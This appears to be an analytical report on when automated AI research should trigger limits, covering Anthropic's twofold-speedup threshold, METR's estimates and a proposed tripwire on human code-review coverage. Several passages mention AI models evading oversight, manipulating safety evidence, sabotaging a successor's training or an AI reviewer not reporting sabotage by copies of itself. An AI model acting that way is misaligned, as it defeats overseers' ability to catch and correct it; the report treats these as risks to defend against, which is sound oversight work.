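Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, and because progress compounds, this is much more than twice the improvement. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, together equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing. At double the rate, the increase in a year is 9² = 81-fold. A speedup of s gives a 9^s-fold increase, so 1.97x gives about 76-fold. METR thought that any speedup from 1.3x to 3x would be unsurprising, which corresponds to increases from 17-fold to 729-fold.

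It makes sense to have a speed threshold as well as a replacement threshold, because research can become much faster long before it can be done without people. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which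 seems right, since a reader of the public report could have assumed a figure such as 1.3.

Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, the company was less confident in this rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had started the speedup in 2025, but it believed AI had since become a key factor in sustaining it. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

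In an October 26 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In a November 2 filing, it admitted that this had already occurred and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026) writes in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the company based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, and that it had not yet found that any current model exceeded the threshold.

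On November 5, METR published its own estimate of the speedup, about twice the old pace. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that he agreed with much of METR's conclusions. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. He conceded that the redactions reduced how much of METR's work outsiders could check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets that might help competitors speed up.

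The next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She reasoned that the pace condition was met because METR had found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before, and that the cause condition was met because METR had judged that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. She also expects the speedup to compound, since better models would make researchers faster still.

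Her argument about the cause of the acceleration is strong. Anthropic requires only that AI plausibly made a substantial contribution, and METR put AI's share at about 80 percent. Even Tadepalli's estimate of less than half could count as substantial.

The argument about pace is weaker, because Anthropic has to compare its progress with two baselines: its old pace and the pace it would have expected without AI. By METR's figure, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old one, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. On these figures, Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling against either baseline. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and it was reasonable to expect one because the pace was near twice the old one and apparently rising.

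Anthropic reached that conclusion itself within days. On November 9, in its report on Mythos 5.2, it wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10 it filed another amendment, stating that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

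Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met when the measurements would have allowed it to wait. Its motives were probably mixed, because a company selling shares benefits from looking fast but can get into trouble for leaving out a known risk. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the company can check the decision. The filing doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects it. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from sharing forecasts of future models' results.

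### What crossing the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause or slow its research. Anthropic plans to do the following, whatever its competitors do:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything"
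- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined
- report on all of this in its risk reports, with review by at least one outside party

Some of this work was under way long before November. For example, Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April. The detailed goals are in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. After the November determination, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that further reports would follow.

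Anthropic sets a higher standard for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even an insider with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. If AI did much of the research behind that argument, the developer should consider whether AI could have manipulated the evidence. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone.

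The company does promise to delay development, but only if it has or is about to have a model that crosses the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. With OpenAI and Google so close behind, this condition will be hard to meet.

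It is also unclear whether the rule on full outside review applies yet. Anthropic must arrange such a review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. In November Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold but that its newest public model had not, so it could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet. The plan for this threshold calls for outside review anyway, but under the full-review rule the reviewer would receive the report within a week of the board, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after publication.

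Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies posing similar risks. The trust can also request an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

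### Why the measurements could not decide it

METR's two ranges for the speedup, 1.5x to 2.8x and 1.1x to 2.9x, both include 2x, so the threshold may or may not have been crossed. Whether Anthropic would have to act depends on the rule for handling that uncertainty. If it had to act when the best estimate reached 2x, METR's 1.9x would not have been enough. If it had to act once it could no longer rule out a doubling, it would easily have crossed the threshold already. If it could wait until it was sure, it would not have to act yet. Anthropic's policy contains no such rule for pace, although the word "plausible" sets a low standard of proof for the cause.

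More data narrow the interval, but slowly. Suppose that a company's models used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index and now gain 28. A new model arrives every 80 days, about the average gap between Anthropic's releases up to April, and its score typically misses the trend line by 2 points. With n models on the new line, the standard error of the slope is:

standard error = typical miss ÷ (gap between models in years × √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12))

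Dividing by the old slope of 14 gives the error in the speedup, and doubling that error gives roughly a 95 percent interval:

| Models on the new line | Time from first to last | Likely range for the measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 days | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| 4 | 240 days | 1.4x to 2.6x |
| 5 | 320 days | 1.6x to 2.4x |
| 8 | 560 days | 1.8x to 2.2x |

After about five months, the company can barely distinguish a doubling from no change. It needs more than ten months to rule out a speedup of 1.5x, and in that time it makes progress that would have taken 21 months at the old rate. If the true speedup is exactly 2x, adding more models will not move the whole interval above the threshold. These estimates are also optimistic, because the example assumes the company knows the old slope exactly.

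A single strong model is poor evidence of a new trend. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. The weaker Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the same line. Todd says such a jump could have ordinary causes. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have caught up, or it may have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which brings gains forward but can't keep doing so at the same rate.

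Unreleased models can help settle some of this sooner by adding data points to the trend line. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in pace afterwards. The internal models made that argument hard to maintain. He also notes that published estimates rose from at least 1.5x in Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 to 1.9x about six weeks later. That rise may reflect a mix of real acceleration and better data.

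The measured speedup depends on the choice of baseline as well as the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores and compared how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to models trained to reason. If that acceleration came before AI contributed much to research, the baseline should include it. Suppose that models gained 10 points a year before reasoning training, 15 in the period just after it, and 28 now. The speedup is 2.8x relative to the first period and 1.9x relative to the second.

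Anthropic's policy uses the fastest earlier rate that lasted at least three model generations. Using the fastest rate is a sensible way to keep old breakthroughs from counting as AI research automation. But the company in the example has reached a doubling if the 15-point period contained two generations, and not if it contained three. Companies release several variants of the same model, so people can disagree about how many generations a period contained.

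METR's estimate also depends on whose models it counts, and it falls to 1.4x when all developers are included. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which can make the later increase look larger than it is. A company that wants its speed threshold to be binding should therefore specify the index, the models and the baseline period before it sees the results.

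### A cap on perplexity

A limit on capability itself would need no baseline for speed. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which is calculated from the pretraining loss:

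perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A company can measure perplexity during pretraining or as soon as it ends, whereas it needs several finished models to measure a slope. Measuring perplexity also doesn't rely on staff reports of how productive they feel.

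Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a company at the limit could keep making its models better at research while the capped number stayed the same. Much recent progress has come from this training. A perplexity cap might still work as one limit among several, but it would be a weak tripwire for research automation.

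### Whether any threshold refers to human review

None of the thresholds depends on how much work people review. Anthropic's policy lists code review among the measures a developer would probably need to prevent sabotage by AI, and its August risk report lists pull request reviews among the controls that can block an agent's action. Neither passage sets a minimum amount of review. If the share of changes that people read fell from 80 percent to 20 percent, Anthropic would not cross any threshold. Its "eyes on everything" plan relies on AI to read the logs.

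Google comes closer with a lower threshold for what it calls stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This threshold concerns whether a model could evade oversight, so the model's score would be the same even if nobody was checking its work. The perplexity proposal ties each new limit to companies' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, but companies could meet such a milestone with automated monitoring.

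The clearest statement about human oversight is in Anthropic's share filing, not its safety policy. As 杨 reports, the company told investors in November that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering policy changes to preserve human control. If Anthropic makes those changes, it will need a way to tell whether supervision is still substantial.

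A speed threshold is a poor substitute because the amount of work to review grows much earlier. Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but in August the company still put its acceleration below twofold. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding consequences. A threshold based on the number of unreviewed changes would be reached earlier and would be easier to measure.

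## Setting a tripwire on review itself

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI does. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, neither company has named a value for any of these figures at which it would limit the work. Setting a tripwire on review would mean naming such a value.

### What a usable tripwire needs

A tripwire has to let people detect a problem, decide what to do and do it before the damage becomes hard to undo. For a mistake in a training recipe, the deadline is roughly the end of the training run, because fixing the model afterwards usually means training it again. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that large runs can take three months or more. A weekly measure leaves time to act during such a run, but a quarterly one may not.

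That margin could shrink. The same paper estimates that if AI took over all AI research and research effort kept paying off at the rates seen so far, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, so a tripwire that took eight weeks to trip would allow more than a year and a half's worth of today's progress first. The estimate assumes that nothing else, such as a lack of computing power for experiments, holds research back, and the evidence on that is mixed.

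False alarms matter too, because they stop sound work and people learn to ignore alarms. The measure should also be hard to keep at an acceptable level without reviewing the work.

Outsiders need to be able to check the reading. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders often can't, because companies define their thresholds differently and frequently rely on private tests. They propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it. Their minimum for AI research uses the observed rate of AI progress, so it has the same problems as Anthropic's twofold test. Data on how many experiments agents run and how those experiments fail are also proprietary, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes.

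Finally, a tripwire needs an action fixed in advance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, set a threshold at the point where a company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, they argue, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. This is a sensible standard, but they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a company could cross this one without that understanding and without triggering any response.

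Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) come closer to a tripwire in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They propose that if automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, companies would get incentives to move resources to new applications or to making further automation safer.

The table compares five measures against these requirements.

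| Measure | Warning time | Noise | Ease of gaming | Can outsiders check it? | Action it points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | About a year | Low until the tests saturate | Moderate | Yes, for released models | None in particular |
| Progress speedup | Little, because models have already improved | High: 1.1x to 2.9x for one company | Moderate, through the choice of index and baseline | Only with private data | Slow the whole company |
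| Review time ÷ cycle time | Weeks for code, months for model generations | Low for code, high for generations | Easy: shorten the reviews | Partly, from release dates | Delay the next model |
| Review coverage | Weeks | Low with a large sample | Easy | Yes, if they draw the sample | Hold unread changes |
| Comprehension | Possibly long, if understanding fades before errors appear | High with few audits | Hard | Yes, if they run the audits | Hold work that nobody understands |

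Benchmarks and speedup make poor tripwires for review because they measure the AI and not the reviewers. The ratio of review time to cycle time is useful for planning, but a company can improve it by reviewing less carefully. Coverage is the best starting point, since it responds within weeks and shows which changes to hold. Its main weakness is that it is much easier to game than a test of comprehension.

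### A control chart for coverage

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots a measure over time and flags any reading too far from the normal range to be chance. Suppose a second person normally reads 80 percent of a company's changes before they are merged, about the rate for ordinary changes in open-source AI projects. Each week an outside evaluator picks 200 merged changes at random and counts how many were read this way.

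Even if coverage stays at 80 percent, the sample will sometimes contain a few more unread changes and sometimes a few less. The standard error gives the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The company sets its alarm limit three standard errors below normal, at about 71.5 percent. A reading that low would occur by chance less than once in ten years.

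If true coverage falls to 70 percent, the alarm trips in a given week about two times in three, so the company will probably know within two weeks. If it falls only to 75 percent, the alarm trips about one week in eight. At 1,000 changes a week, that smaller fall leaves an extra 50 changes unread each week, or about 400 on average before the alarm trips.

A sample of 800 changes would halve the standard error and catch the smaller fall much sooner, but it would take four times as much checking. A cumulative test, which adds up small shortfalls, takes less checking than the larger sample. Each week the evaluator subtracts the reading from 77.5, the midpoint between 80 and 75, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. The alarm trips when the total passes 8.

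| Week | Coverage in the sample | 77.5 minus coverage | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 74.0% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 75.5% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 73.5% | 4.0 | 11.0 |

None of these readings is below 71.5 percent, but the cumulative test trips in week 5. On average, it trips about four weeks after a fall to 75 percent instead of eight, and its false alarms are about as rare.

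The formula assumes that review coverage is steady, but coverage can drop when reviewers go on holiday or when one team under deadline pressure merges dozens of unread changes in a day. The company should therefore run the chart for a few months before attaching consequences to it, and widen the limits if normal weeks vary more than the formula predicts.

After that, it should keep the baseline fixed. If it recalculated "normal" every quarter, coverage could fall by three points each time, perhaps without triggering an alarm, and go from 80 percent to 68 percent in a year.

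A control chart detects changes from the normal review rate, but that rate may already be too low. For training recipes and safety-related code, the company should set a fixed minimum review rate, probably 100 percent. The chart also doesn't measure volume, so the company needs a separate limit on the number of unread changes.

### How coverage can stay high without real review

If low review coverage can trigger an alarm that stops a team's work, the team has a reason to keep its coverage figure high. Suppose a team merges 100 changes and reviewers actually read 60 of them. The table shows how the team could report much higher coverage.

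| What the team does | Counted as reviewed | Total counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts honestly | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Approves 30 of the other changes without reading them | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Bundles the 40 unread changes into two large ones | 60 | 62 | 97% |
| Relabels 25 unread changes as automatic edits that need no review | 60 | 75 | 80% |

Every method except honest counting keeps the team above the 71.5 percent limit, even though nobody has read any more code. This can happen without bad faith, as when a tired reviewer approves a change because the tests passed, or an engineer combines several small changes because one approval is quicker to get than ten.

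Bundling and relabelling are fairly easy to counter. The evaluator can also calculate coverage by lines, which bundling doesn't affect, and can draw part of the sample from the changes the team has excluded. A team might also avoid the count by starting a training run from code it never merges. Bodkin and colleagues note that hidden projects are hard to run at scale because companies track large uses of computing power. An evaluator could therefore start from the list of large training runs and check whether someone reviewed the code behind each one.

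Rubber-stamping is harder to detect because its record looks the same as that of a real review, so the company also needs to measure the depth of review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of open-source projects in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release. In their own data, review coverage of ordinary changes held steady while comments per line fell by about half, so a tripwire on coverage alone would not have tripped.

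Comments are a poor measure of review depth for a tripwire, because a reviewer can ask an AI to write them. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a better measure, since someone has to find the errors. But a reviewer could also use an AI to find them, so the company also needs to check what people themselves understand.

A full comprehension audit takes too long to do every week, but a short version would be enough here. The evaluator picks ten approved changes at random from each weekly sample and gives each change's reviewer ten minutes to explain, without AI, what the change does and how it could fail. If a third of approvals are rubber stamps, the chance that none of the ten is a rubber stamp is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent.

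The checks also allow the evaluator to correct the coverage figure:

real coverage = reported coverage × share of approvals the reviewer can explain

For the team that reported 90 percent, this gives the true figure of 0.90 × 2/3, or 60 percent. Ten checks are too few for a precise estimate, but the 130 or so in a quarter would give the share to within about eight percentage points. Some honest reviewers will have forgotten the details, so the evaluator should ask within a few days and expect a few failures even in a careful team.

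Chan and colleagues recommend using metrics together because each can make up for the others' weaknesses. This also produces more false alarms. Three independent alarms that each go off by chance once in 14 years will together produce a false alarm about once in five years, which is still rare enough to take every alarm seriously.

### Which action to attach

The mildest useful action is to hold the unread changes, and any release or training run that depends on them, until someone has read them. The hold also has to cover internal use. It is precise and easy to reverse, but it doesn't slow the agents, so a team seriously short of reviewers will soon have a long queue.

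The next step is to limit how much the agents produce:

permitted changes per week = review hours ÷ (hours per proper review × required coverage)

The earlier team has 200 review hours and 1,200 changes a week. If each review takes half an hour and 80 percent of changes must be reviewed, the team can accept only 500 changes a week, so it would have to cut its agents' output by more than half. It could raise the limit by adding reviewers or making changes easier to check. It could also raise it by redefining a proper review as ten minutes, so it should first have to show that ten-minute reviews catch as many planted errors as half-hour ones.

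Lifland and colleagues propose much stronger measures in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. They would have the US government require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses. For example, at least 70 percent might go to running models for outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable, including running research agents. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. They would then have little reason to disguise other work as safety research, since competitors would get the results.

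They also propose a mandatory lag, under which a company would have to wait at least, say, nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This would help outside evaluators a great deal. METR's slowest review of Anthropic's summer models appeared 113 days after the cut-off date, so under a nine-month lag it would have come out well before those models could do any research. The lag would also delay when a model becomes able to sabotage its successor's training.

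The lag would help code reviewers less. In December 2026, Anthropic could still use Opus 4.6, released in February, and agents running on an older model can also produce code faster than people can read it. Limiting computing power would reduce the volume of code more directly. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other models took over most of the computing power. A limit covering all capabilities research would prevent that.

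Lifland and colleagues don't link either measure to review. They would start aggressive pacing roughly when AI fully automates software engineering. They acknowledge that fixed shares gain most of their time at lower capability levels, when extra time is less valuable. Enforcing either measure would require auditors inside the companies, and to enforce the lag, those auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

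Measures this drastic would be out of proportion to one bad week. A reading of 71.5 percent means that people read about 17 fewer of the 200 sampled changes than usual. It makes more sense to increase the response if the problem persists:

| Signal | Action | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| One weekly reading below 71.5 percent | Hold unread changes and everything that depends on them | Someone has read them |
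| The cumulative test trips, or reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Limit agents' output to what reviewers can examine | Four normal weeks in a row |
| Many reviewers can't explain what they approved | Apply the same limit, and audit the teams concerned | Those teams pass |
| Any alarm lasts three months | Let no newer model do research, and move computing power to other uses | An outside evaluator confirms that review has recovered |

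The periods are guesses that a trial could improve. It matters more that nobody has to make a new decision when an alarm trips. Anthropic declared its speed threshold met nearly four months after the date by which METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed it. With a review tripwire, the evaluator's reading would start the hold, which would stay in place during any appeal.

### Objections

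Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on red lines, defined in the study as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed.

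One problem with a precise limit, a forecasting researcher told the interviewers, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. "AI that improves itself" describes the danger fairly well, but nobody can measure it, and even an ordinary compiler might qualify. A benchmark score is easy to measure but may have little to do with the danger.

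The objection is weaker against a tripwire on review, which measures whether a particular safeguard is working, not when AI becomes dangerous. It still partly applies, because coverage can stop reflecting how much real review takes place. The random comprehension checks are meant to detect this. The company should also revise its measures on a fixed schedule, and never while an alarm is active.

Some of the researchers worried that a red line would be set too early and hold back useful work, or too late to help when people need it. A company researcher expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A tripwire on review depends less on predicting the right moment. If the agents turn out to be harmless, the company has reviewed more code than it needed to, and it can relax the limit.

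Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and often brought up transparency themselves. Transparency and thresholds work well together, since outsiders can't check whether a tripwire has been crossed without seeing the readings. But publishing a falling figure doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before agents wrote most of the code at these companies, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. They therefore show researchers' arguments better than they show how many researchers hold each view. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The description is partly praise, because a crude rule is harder to argue with when a deadline is near.

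Competition is a more serious obstacle. A company that cuts its agents' output by more than half will fall behind one that doesn't, and Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause for a similar reason. A professor in the study by Field and colleagues expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

A narrow tripwire is still practical for a company acting alone. In the earlier coverage example, people left six of the week's ten changes to training recipes unread. Reading those at half an hour each would take three hours a week, and it would be hard to argue that a company could lose its lead by doing so.

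A limit on all changes probably needs rules shared across companies. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger, others face pressure to match it, and that a shared minimum reduces this pressure. Governments could impose such a minimum, but Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. A published formula that applies to every company would make this harder.

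Rules in one country would not bind companies elsewhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, because much of China's progress draws on American models and methods. The estimate is rough, but holding unread changes for a few weeks would use up very little of that lead.

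The remaining objection is that human reading may be the wrong standard. Chan and colleagues accept that AI tools could oversee research better or more cheaply than people. If so, a tripwire on human coverage would force companies to keep using the worse method. But Clymer and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

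A company can write the tripwire so that whether AI reviews count depends on evidence. Suppose people catch 60 percent of the errors planted in routine code, and an AI reviewer catches 75 out of 100. The AI's true rate is then probably between 66 and 82 percent, so it is better than people at finding errors of that kind. The company could count the AI's reviews towards coverage of routine code, as long as people continued to read a random sample.

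The same test would not justify letting an AI take over review of changes to training recipes or the monitoring software. Planted errors measure how well an AI reviewer finds ordinary mistakes, but not whether it would report sabotage by another copy of itself. People who keep reading these changes are also still able to step in if the AI reviewer fails.
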